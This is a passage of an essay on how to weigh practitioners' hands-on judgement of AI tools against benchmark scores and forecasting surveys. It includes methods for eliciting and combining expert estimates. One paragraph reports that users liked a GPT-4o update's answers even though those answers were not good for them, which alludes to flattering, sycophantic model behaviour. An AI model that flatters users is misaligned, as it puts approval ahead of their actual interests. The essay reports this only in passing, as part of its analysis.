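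Meanwhile, AI scores on security tests were rising fast. The best score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, rose from 35% to 82% during 2025.

The two are compatible because every competition task contains a flaw, while nearly all of curl's code is sound. A hypothetical tool might detect 90% of real flaws and wrongly flag 2% of sound functions (small units of code). On a benchmark made up only of flawed functions, it would score 90%. In a real program where one function in 1,000 has a flaw, it would raise about 22 false alarms for each flaw it found, so only about 4% of its reports would be right. These numbers are invented, but they show how a tool with an excellent score can send a maintainer mostly false alarms.

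In autumn 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible problems he had found with AI-assisted code analysers. Stenberg was impressed, and the project fixed dozens of bugs as a result. But the bad reports kept coming, and in January 2026 Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying for reports.

Stenberg was judging what people sent him, which depended on who was using AI as well as on the AI. A reward attracts people who know little about security and have nothing to lose by sending in a guess. His complaint in July was good evidence about the burden on maintainers, but even then it was clearly not good evidence about what an expert could do with the best tools.

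### Mathematicians and the speed of progress

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. The best model at the time solved 2% of them. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, looked at some of the problems and expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years.

A month later, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Epoch AI reported in a review of AI progress forecasts that the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%.

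Scores rose much faster than Tao's remark suggested, but he may have been more accurate about the problems he saw. About a quarter of FrontierMath is at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so a model could score 40.7% without solving any research-level problems. Models can also sometimes guess the right answer from an informal argument, without the proof a mathematician would want.

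In November 2024, there was very little evidence from which to predict how fast scores would rise. A single score of 2% does not show a trend, and mathematicians who tried the models of the day would have found them hopeless at such problems. After o3, people overestimated progress instead. One Epoch AI researcher expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by the end of 2025, and thought even 75% was reasonable.

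Competition mathematics surprised the experts more. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, specialists in the field had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, had given it 2.3%.

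### Does experience make people better forecasters?

In the same tournament, specialists and superforecasters predicted progress on three AI benchmarks: MATH, MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Both groups underestimated progress on all three, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The institute now surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to predict the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

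This failure is less dramatic than it seems. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. Still, the experts expected models to solve about two problems in 2026 and five by 2030, and one model had solved five by about the start of 2026.

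Forecasters did much better in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted where several measures would stand a year later. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was still open, and the scores in brackets are those after the announcement.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
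| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

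The median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close. The overall median for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The median was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered after.

Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. These ranges contained the result between 70% and 87% of the time on the benchmarks, which is quite good calibration, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

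Part of the error on revenue came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, still well short of $30.4 billion.

Participants gave OpenAI's models only a 30% chance of reaching the company's "high" risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the models reached it. Many participants had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help. They predicted test scores better than they predicted AI's effects in the world, where they underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

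AI Digest has not published scores by occupation or by how much people used AI, so we don't know whether people who used it every day did better. 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of these had five years or less. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third and the forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th, but the results of two well-known people are little evidence about the other 419.

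The only published comparison divides people by whether they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. On the benchmark questions, those who expected this averaged −0.014 and the others averaged 0.059, where higher is better. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39), and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

In the institute's surveys, specialists and superforecasters usually give similar forecasts. When they differ, the specialists tend to expect more progress, which has made their benchmark forecasts more accurate. This may be because they know more about AI or because they are more optimistic about it, since optimistic forecasts tend to be more accurate when progress is fast. The results also don't isolate the effect of hands-on experience, because some of the specialists are economists or policy researchers who may never have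 used a coding agent.

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-term questions, often about geopolitics, and their skill may not carry over to forecasting AI benchmark results. Questions about AI's effect on society also depend on regulation and on how quickly companies adopt new tools, and AI researchers are not necessarily experts on either. The specialists' small lead on benchmarks may therefore not extend to other questions.

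### What the disagreements have in common

Hands-on judgement did better when a score measured something other than what people needed. Users' ratings of GPT-4o showed that they liked its answers, not that the answers were good for them. Chatbot Arena's voters rated a version of Llama 4 that was not available to the public, and image benchmarks covered only part of a radiologist's job. Maintainers would not merge about half of the AI patches that passed automatic tests.

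Tests and trend lines were better than hands-on judgement at predicting how long a tool's limits would last. Karpathy's experience in October taught him a lot about the agents available then, but not how good agents would be in December. Likewise, Stenberg could not have predicted from many bad reports that a good list would arrive a few months later.

A trend in test scores mainly helps predict future test scores. Radiology benchmarks improved for years while the number of radiologists grew. Forecasters predicted most benchmarks well but greatly underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would rise. The effects of AI can therefore come more slowly or more quickly than people expect from the scores.

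We should be careful about drawing general rules from these episodes, because remembered disagreements are not a random sample. People remember the GPT-4o update because the testers' unease came before a public failure. When testers are uneasy and nothing goes wrong, people rarely write about it. Suppose testers have misgivings about 10 of 50 updates, and serious problems turn up in one of those 10 and one of the other 40. The misgivings are a useful warning, since the risk is 10% when testers have them and 2.5% when they don't. But nine of the ten misgivings are false alarms, which we would miss if we looked only at the case people remember.

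Similarly, a famous programmer who changes his mind about agents is more likely to make the news than one who tries them again and still finds them useless. Most of these episodes also come from 2025, when models improved quickly, which makes people who trusted trend lines look wiser than sceptics. A year of slow progress could easily have made the sceptics look wiser.

Forecasting surveys avoid some of this bias, because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers and count wrong predictions as well as right ones. They are the best record we have of how well people predict AI progress, but most of their questions are about benchmarks, and none of the published results show how much each forecaster had used the AI tools.

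## How can practitioner judgement be collected so that it deserves more weight?

People who run surveys or expert panels can avoid many of the errors in practitioner reports, and the easiest place to start is the wording of the questions. Because "more productive" can mean many things, METR recommends defining the quantity carefully and asking about value instead of speed. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues also advise stating the period, the units and any conditions. For example, a question about working time should say whether to count the minutes spent waiting for an agent.

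### Wording the questions

Unfamiliar units make a question harder to answer. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) warn against asking experts for a quantity in a form they don't usually think in. A programmer may be fairly sure that AI cut the time for a task by 70% to 90%. Expressed as a multiple, that is anything from 3.3 to 10 times as fast. It is better to ask how many hours the task takes with and without AI, and let the analyst convert the answers.

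Asking about particular recent tasks reduces memory errors. The organiser could pick five tasks at random from each person's records for the past week, because people who choose their own examples will probably think of the most striking ones. Participants still have to guess how long each task would have taken without AI, but this should be easier for a bug they fixed on Tuesday than for a whole year's work.

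Answer options can also be too coarse. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised a staff survey whose lowest option was a chance below 50%, which covers both 1% and 49%. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people give any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording, because the survey asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see", which could encourage people to understate what the model can do.

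A single number doesn't show how sure someone is. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend asking for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident the person is that the true value is in that range. The extremes come first so that people consider them seriously before settling on a best estimate.

People will state different levels of confidence in their ranges, so the analyst rescales them to a common level, such as 80%. The new lower limit is *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*, where *B* is the best estimate, *L* the lowest value, *C* the stated confidence and *S* the common level. The upper limit works the same way. Suppose a programmer thinks AI saves between 2 and 8 hours a week, most likely 5, and is 60% sure of the range. The 80% range is then 1 to 9 hours. An earlier experiment found that people were less overconfident when they chose their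 own confidence level than when the organisers set one.

Asking for the same quantity in two ways helps to catch careless answers. METR gave each response penalty points for contradictions. For example, someone might say that last month's work would have taken three months without AI, but also that they would have produced 80% as much value without it. The first answer implies an uplift of 3 and the second an uplift of 1.25, a large enough gap to earn a point. METR removed the 10 worst of its 359 responses. About a third of all responses had no flags, and the most common problem was an impossible division of working time. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because someone can overestimate the benefit of AI by the same amount each time.

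Extra questions also tire people. Many of METR's respondents complained of survey fatigue, and METR would make its next survey shorter. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues suggest asking at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work.

### Choosing who answers

A random sample with a high response rate is usually better evidence than a large number of volunteers. Suppose a company emails all 200 of its programmers, and 40 reply that AI saves them five hours a week on average. If the other 160 save nothing, the true average is only one hour. If the company instead picks 40 programmers at random and 36 reply with the same average, the average for all 40 is at least 4.5 hours, assuming that AI slows nobody down. There is still some sampling error, but the high response rate prevents the result from reflecting only the views of enthusiasts.

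Getting a high response rate, such as 36 answers out of 40, takes work. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend inviting people personally, logging who has replied, and phoning anyone who hasn't responded within three or four days. Payment alone may not be enough, since METR's paid respondents received $200 on average but very few of the people it emailed took part.

The organiser of a small panel has to choose people individually. Age, experience, publications and recommendations from peers help to find candidates, but Hemming, Burgman and colleagues say these are very poor guides to who will estimate well. They suggest a varied group of 10 to 20 people who can understand the questions, although accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12 people.

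*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few experts know both their own field and AI development well, and that participants thought meaningful estimates require both. It may help to put questions about each to different people. Lawyers who have used a model can judge the contracts it writes without knowing how quickly AI is improving, and other people can forecast what the next model will be able to do.

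The survey should record which model each person used, with what tools and for how long. Otherwise, readers can mistake an accurate opinion of last year's model for an opinion of the current one. In its review, METR was especially sceptical that people who had hardly used a model could judge the most that anyone could get out of it.

METR also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much more value AI helps employees produce. It expects them to give less biased answers because their knowledge is closer to that of the people who decide what to spend on AI tools. This is plausible, but METR has not tested it. Managers can compare the output of several people, but much of what they know about AI's effect comes from those people. A manager who pushed for the tools also has a motive to believe they work. We would learn more by asking managers and staff about the same team and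 investigating the largest disagreements.

If the organiser wants to clarify answers afterwards, it is safer to contact everyone, or a random selection. Questioning only the people with unwelcome answers may pressure them to change their minds.

### Checking answers against results

The best way to find out whether people can judge an AI tool is to have them write down predictions and compare these with what happens. For example, before giving an agent a task, a programmer could record how likely they think it is that the result will need no corrections.

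The Brier score is a simple way to mark such predictions. It is the average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. Suppose a programmer gives each of ten tasks a 90% chance of success, and seven succeed. The score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25, which is no better than saying 50% every time. Someone who said 70% every time would have scored 0.21.

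To check their estimates of how much time AI saves, people can forecast how long a task will take and then flip a coin to decide whether to use AI, as in METR's trials. One person can do this alone, but needs many tasks. Suppose actual times typically differ from the forecasts by a factor of 1.8 in either direction. With 56 tasks done with AI and 56 without, a true time saving of 20% would have only an even chance of being statistically significant. Ten colleagues who benefit about equally from AI could reach the same total by doing about 11 tasks each.

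Software should record developers' hours where possible, because developers in METR's second trial found it hard to report their own hours when they used agents. A log of when the agent ran and what the developer did meanwhile would make it easier to separate time spent working from time spent waiting for the agent.

To find out whether a new model is better than an old one, users can compare the two models' answers in random order, with the names hidden. If the models are equally good, the new one will win 15 or more of 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time. Users can also guess which model wrote each answer. If most guesses are right, they may be recognising the models' styles, and their expectations could still affect the verdict.

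Surveying the same people again keeps changes in who responds from being mistaken for changes in the tools. METR wants to do this with its respondents, who have already forecast their value uplift for March 2027, and it could then compare each person's forecast with their later answer. The comparison would reveal who expected too much from future models, but not who always exaggerates by the same factor, because both numbers are self-reported.

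Another check is to ask what people would give up to keep their AI tools. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of a large benefit, because it had to use an AI model to estimate salaries and some people offered more than their entire salary. Employers also receive much of the value of employees' extra work. METR suggests asking employers the same question and taking away some respondents' access for a month, which would give people a reason to answer carefully. Even then, people might offer a lot because they enjoy working with AI, even if they don't achieve more with it.

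### The IDEA protocol

When there is little data to check answers against, experts can still check each other's reasoning. The IDEA protocol organises this into four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Researchers developed it in response to Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions, and later tested it in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency.

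Each expert first researches the questions and answers them privately, giving a lowest value, a highest value, a best estimate and a level of confidence. The organisers then send everyone a chart of the answers under code names. Next, the experts discuss the differences, and a facilitator asks questions such as what could make the true figure much higher or lower. Finally, each expert gives a second private estimate, and the organisers average these.

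Private estimates make it harder for a senior or talkative member to sway the others. The discussion is meant to reveal misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts do not have to agree at the end. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues suggest holding back most background information until after the first round, because people tend to stay too close to any figure they see.

In one example, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Their first estimates averaged 10.16. After a discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. But all except one had put the density at 0.5 or less from the start, so the median would have been fairly close without any discussion. The discussion helped mainly because the group found and corrected one extreme answer. Similarly, a programmer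 who says AI saves 30 hours a week may realise during a discussion that most of those hours are for work they would never have done by hand.

Researchers have begun to use the protocol to estimate AI risk. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts were shown the hardest task a hypothetical model could solve on the Cybench benchmark. They then estimated the chance that a criminal group with access to that model would successfully develop and deploy malware. This let them use their knowledge of cybercrime without having to predict how fast AI would improve.

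*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the protocol to more parts of the problem, using a convenience sample of nine experts. One ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons. At 15 to 20 questions a day, that is about three days' work, though it may go faster when several questions differ only in how capable the model is. With so many questions, experts may well give less thought to the later ones.

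### Cooke's classical model

The IDEA protocol normally gives every expert's final estimate equal weight. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, instead gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. These are questions whose answers the experts don't know but the organisers already know or will soon learn.

For each question, an expert gives three values that the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. Over many questions, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest.

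The calibration score measures how well an expert's results match this pattern. The analyst calculates 2*M* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *M* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true answers in each interval and *p* is the expected share. A chi-square test with three degrees of freedom converts the result into the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

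Experts could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also uses an information score, which is higher for more concentrated estimates. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and is zero if calibration is below a cut-off, often 0.05.

In this example, three programmers answer ten calibration questions about their team's use of AI. The information scores are invented, but the calibration scores follow from the formula.

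| Programmer | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 59% |
| Ben | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 41% |
| Carla | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |

Carla gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them. Suppose the three then estimate how many hours a week AI saves the team, and their estimates have averages of 3, 5 and 16 hours. The combined average is 8 hours with equal weights and 3.8 hours with Cooke's weights.

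The difference between Ana's and Ben's calibration scores means very little. Hanea and Nane show how two experts could get these scores if they gave identical ranges and differed on only four middle values. The second expert got all four exactly right but received the lower score, because the scoring rule counts a true answer that equals the middle value as falling below it. They advise against reading much into the difference when both scores are above about 0.05. But the weights are proportional to the scores, so such a difference can still affect the result.

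Calibration questions should resemble the questions being studied, and Hanea and Nane recommend using at least 15 of them. A software team could ask its engineers to predict how many of the next 50 AI-written changes reviewers will accept without edits, and would know the answer within weeks. But skill at such questions may not carry over to estimating how AI affects a company's output over several years.

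Good calibration is rare, even among professionals. In older studies that used the method, 73% of 322 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Across 74 studies, only 6.7% of combined estimates scored that low. The combined estimates included some that gave every expert equal weight, so a panel can be useful even if most of its members are badly calibrated.

### Do performance weights beat a simple average?

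In a 2017 analysis of 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did better than equal weights in all but one. Some such comparisons unfairly favour performance weights because they test the weights on the same questions used to set them.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) weighted experts by their performance on about 80% of the calibration questions and tested the weights on the rest. Performance weights had a better combined score for calibration and informativeness than equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. Their average calibration score was lower (0.43 against 0.54), but their more informative estimates made up for this.

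Cooke and colleagues got a larger improvement from the way they combined the answers. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but the average of the experts' median estimates was 533. When Cooke and colleagues instead combined the experts' whole probability distributions, the median of the result was close to 200 with either kind of weights. A few very high guesses can raise an average a lot, but they mostly affect the upper end of a combined distribution.

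Across all the studies, averaging the middle values typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Most of the gain therefore came from collecting ranges and combining the distributions. Performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12% (1.46/1.65 = 0.88).

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges, as the IDEA protocol usually does, can also be misleading. If one expert is 90% sure that the answer is between 0 and 1, and another that it is between 10 and 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues compared this method with combining the experts' whole distributions, using 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef and 58 experts in eight groups. Ranges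 that should have contained 90% of the true answers typically contained 77% with averaging and 85% with combined distributions. Weighting experts by performance gave narrower ranges than weighting them equally, and the ranges were no less well calibrated, but the researchers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. They stress that performance weights may not always help.

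Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, argue that only experiments can show whether giving experts unequal weights is useful. The studies in Cooke's database are professional projects that organisations commissioned to answer practical questions, not to compare weighting methods. Cooke also has a stake in the success of his own method.

To test whether some experts score well only by luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers between members of each panel. If luck explained the differences between experts, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones, but they did not. This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better within a study, but it doesn't show that someone who judged one AI model well will judge the next one well.

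Equal weights are probably sensible for most surveys of AI users. They need no calibration questions, and Hemming, Hanea and colleagues found them more reliable than picking the expert with the best credentials. Performance weights are worth the extra effort when the decision is important and the organisers can find enough relevant calibration questions.

### Judging a single report

Readers can ask similar questions about a single post or interview. Which model did the person use, with what tools and for how long? Which tasks did they try, and did those come from their own work? How many did they try, including the failures? Did anyone run the code or check the facts, or did the output just look good? Is the person comparing the model with an older one, with a rival, or with working without AI? Do they stand to gain customers, readers or a bigger budget from what they say? Suppose a programmer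 writes that they gave a new model 30 bugs from their own project, and that colleagues accepted 19 of its fixes, compared with 11 from the previous model on the same bugs. This is useful evidence about that kind of work, even from an enthusiast. A post that only calls the model a huge leap may be a reason to try it, but it is very weak evidence of what the model can do.

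## How should a forecaster combine practitioner reports with benchmark results?

A forecaster who wants to know how much AI speeds up programmers might have a survey in which programmers report a 3x speedup, and a benchmark on which the best model solves 80% of coding tasks. The forecaster can't sensibly average 3x and 80%, so they first have to turn both into estimates of the same quantity, for the same people at the same time.

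Forecasters may need to adjust survey answers before using them. The 3x median in METR's survey of technical workers was for speed, so a forecast of the value of people's work should start from the survey's lower medians for value. A forecast for a whole company also has to account for employees who use AI less than the respondents do.

Converting the benchmark score into a speed uplift requires several more assumptions. Suppose coding takes up 20 hours of a 40-hour week, and instructing the AI and checking its work takes 15% of the time a task would take by hand. If the AI succeeds on 80% of tasks and the programmer redoes the rest, coding takes 15% + 20% = 35% of the usual time, or 7 hours. The whole week's work then takes 27 hours, a speed uplift of 40/27, or about 1.5.

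If only half of the solutions that pass the tests are good enough to use, which is roughly what METR found when project maintainers reviewed them, the success rate falls to 40% and the uplift to 1.1. If every passing solution is usable and coding takes up 28 hours of the week instead of 20, the uplift is 1.8. The benchmark score is 80% in all three cases, so most of the uncertainty comes from converting that score into uplift.

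### Asking experts to convert the score

Often nobody has measured the steps between a benchmark score and the outcome that matters, so researchers ask experts to estimate them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to do this for risks such as cyberattacks. They choose a scenario and break it into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance an attack succeeds and the damage it does. They first estimate these factors for attackers without AI, then ask experts how each would change if the attackers had a model with a given benchmark score. A simulation combines the answers into an estimate such as the expected damage per year.

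This method lets people tell later whether the forecast was wrong. If the forecast implies ten times as much damage and the yearly figures hardly change, something in it needs fixing. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

The pilot study in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* shows how much risk estimates depend on the experts. The experts started from a 25% chance that a criminal group would succeed in developing and deploying malware without AI. They raised this to 30–35% if the group had the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% if it had a model that could solve even the hardest tasks on the Cybench benchmark.

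Two groups of experts worked separately from the same material and reached different conclusions. One question was about a model for which the hardest solvable task was one that had taken the fastest human team 42 minutes. Final estimates ranged from 35% to 45% in one group, while everyone in the other said 27% or 28%. The group with the higher estimates thought such a model would help criminals a lot because many of them have limited technical skills. The other group thought that developing real malware is much messier than solving isolated puzzles, and that few people know how to use a model well for it.

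This disagreement is about what the score means outside the benchmark, so a more accurate score would not settle it. The study calls this problem the inference gap and recommends measuring uplift directly where possible.

The study had other weaknesses. The experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. They also made different assumptions about whether the model could solve a task once or consistently. Only seven experts answered every question, spending about 15 minutes on each task. The researchers discarded some answers because two people had misunderstood what they were estimating.

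The larger study in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* found that experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Experts also disagreed more when the benchmark task was harder, which is a problem for forecasters because the harder tasks are the ones future models will solve. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

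Combining the probabilities of the steps can add another error. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that most current risk models treat the steps as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step is probably good at the others. Suppose an attack requires three steps, and a new AI model is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 30% chance. The average chance at each step is 60%, so a forecaster who assumes independence would get 0.6³, or 22%, for the whole attack. The correct figure is the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³, which is 38%.

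Because experts are scarce, researchers have also tried using language models to make the estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared panels of five AI "experts" with human panels and found that the AI panels came close to the human medians on probabilities, but not on quantities such as the number of attackers. Agreement between the panels doesn't prove that either kind is accurate, since nobody knows the true values.

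### Bias, noise and precision

Once both sources give an estimate of the same quantity, a simple model can combine them:

log(reported value) = log(true value) + bias + noise

The bias is the error a source usually makes, such as programmers' tendency to overrate their own speedup. The noise is the remaining error, which can go in either direction. Logarithms are convenient because people probably misjudge uplift by a factor, not by a fixed amount. METR considers such errors plausible for its survey.

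The forecaster subtracts each source's bias, then weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its noise. If the noise in the two sources is independent, these weights give the smallest possible error.

The table applies the model to a survey median of 3x and a benchmark-based estimate of 1.5x. The survey correction uses the 1.49-fold error from METR's early-2025 trial. The standard deviations are assumptions. A log standard deviation of 0.5 means the true value is within a factor of about 1.65 of the estimate two-thirds of the time. At 0.4, the factor is about 1.5.

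| | Survey | Benchmark-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed uplift before correction | 3.0x | 1.5x |
| Correction for usual bias | Divide by 1.49 | None |
| Speed uplift after correction | 2.0x | 1.5x |
| Log standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Precision | 1/0.25 = 4 | 1/0.16 = 6.25 |
| Weight | 39% | 61% |

The natural logarithms of the corrected estimates are 0.70 and 0.41. Their weighted average is 0.39 × 0.70 + 0.61 × 0.41 = 0.52, or an uplift of about 1.7x. The precisions add up to 10.25, so the combined standard deviation is 1/√10.25 = 0.31, and the 95% range is roughly 0.9x to 3.1x. On these assumptions, there is about a 5% chance that AI slows programmers down and a 29% chance that it at least doubles their speed.

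The range is too narrow if the two sources tend to be wrong in the same direction. They quite likely do, because programmers read about benchmark results before they answer surveys, and the experts who interpret the benchmarks use the same AI tools and read the same posts as the programmers. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the weights stay the same, the standard deviation rises to 0.38 and the range widens to roughly 0.8x–3.6x. The chance of an uplift of 3x or more rises from about 3% to between 6% and 7%.

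Strictly, the forecaster should also change the weights. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the survey falls from 39% to 29%, but this only moves the estimate from 1.7x to 1.6x. With a correlation of 0.8, the survey should get no weight, because nearly everything it could add is already in the more precise benchmark-based estimate. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a formal model of this kind and also finds that the result is quite sensitive to how much the sources depend on each other.

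One weakness of the formula is that the width of the range doesn't depend on how far apart the two estimates are. If the corrected survey figure were 6x and the benchmark-based one 1.2x, the formula would give 2.2x, with a range of 1.2x to 4.1x, which is proportionally no wider than before. But with these standard deviations, two independent estimates should differ by a factor of five only about 1% of the time. A forecaster who sees such a gap should check whether the two figures refer to the same quantity before combining them.

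### Is the correction out of date?

Dividing by 1.49 is the most doubtful step in the example because the figure comes from one small trial with outdated tools. The developers in that trial also estimated the effect on a defined set of tasks, while respondents to METR's 2026 survey considered their work in general and mostly had coding agents.

The bias could have shrunk since METR's trial, which got a lot of attention and has probably led some people to lower their estimates. It could also have grown, because agents make it easier to produce work that looks like it saved a lot of time, and running several at once makes it harder to keep track of time. Developers in the experiment by Peng and colleagues underestimated their gain, so we can't be sure that every correction should be downward.

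We also don't know whether the error is multiplicative or additive. Developers in the trial thought tasks took 80% as long with AI as without it, but they took 119% as long. That is an error of 39 percentage points, or a factor of 1.49. If someone reports a 3x speedup, they think tasks take 33% as long. Dividing the speedup by 1.49 corrects it to 2.0x, but adding 39 points to the time corrects it to 72%, a speedup of only 1.4x.

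| Correction to the survey's 3x | Corrected survey figure | Combined with the benchmark-based 1.5x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0x | 2.0x |
| Divide by 1.49 | 2.0x | 1.7x |
| Add 39 percentage points to the time | 1.4x | 1.45x |

Published research does not yet show which correction is best. METR notes that surveys have tended to report larger gains than experiments, but most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later. Some of the difference may therefore be due to better AI.

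The correction also covers only people's mistakes in judging their own speed. A forecaster who thinks enthusiasts were more likely to answer the survey should correct for this separately, or at least use a larger standard deviation. It would be better to measure the bias again by timing a small random sample of the people surveyed.

### Why many agreeing voices add little

A standard deviation of 0.5 is reasonable even for a survey of 349 people. Averaging that many answers nearly eliminates independent errors, but people who use the same tools, read the same posts and answer the same badly worded question will make some of the same mistakes, and these remain in the average however many people take part.

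If any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, then *n* reports are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, but *r* stays the same, so the number of independent reports can never exceed 1/*r*. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the shared error as one that does not fall as the number of experts grows.

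| Reports | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.3 | Worth if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 349 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.3, 349 people count as about 3.3 independent ones, and the last 339 of them add only 0.6. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper limits on precision "remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) points out that with perfect correlation, a large number of experts is no more accurate than one. A panel of five AI "experts" that all run on the same model may come close to perfect correlation, even if each has different instructions.

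The formula also shows where a standard deviation of 0.5 could come from. Suppose one person's estimate has a log standard deviation of 0.9, so it is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The average of 3.3 independent estimates then has a standard deviation of 0.9/√3.3, or about 0.5. If the forecaster wrongly treated all 349 reports as independent, the standard deviation would be only 0.05. The survey would then get nearly 99% of the weight, and the combined estimate would be 2.0x with a range of 1.8x to 2.2x, which leaves out most of the real uncertainty.

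The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. We can't determine the right figure from the survey, because if everyone overestimates by the same factor, their answers agree as closely as if everyone were right. The two groups in the malware study are a small example. People in each group discussed the question together and reached similar estimates, but the groups differed by far more than one would expect from the agreement within the second group.

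Forecasters can learn more from the same effort by consulting people who are likely to make different mistakes. Ten programmers from ten companies, using different tools on different kinds of code, are probably worth more than 100 from one team. Evidence from a different method is better still. Suppose a recent randomised trial found a speed uplift of 1.2x, with a log standard deviation of 0.2. Its precision would be 25, so it would get 71% of the weight and lower the combined estimate in our example from 1.7x to 1.3x.

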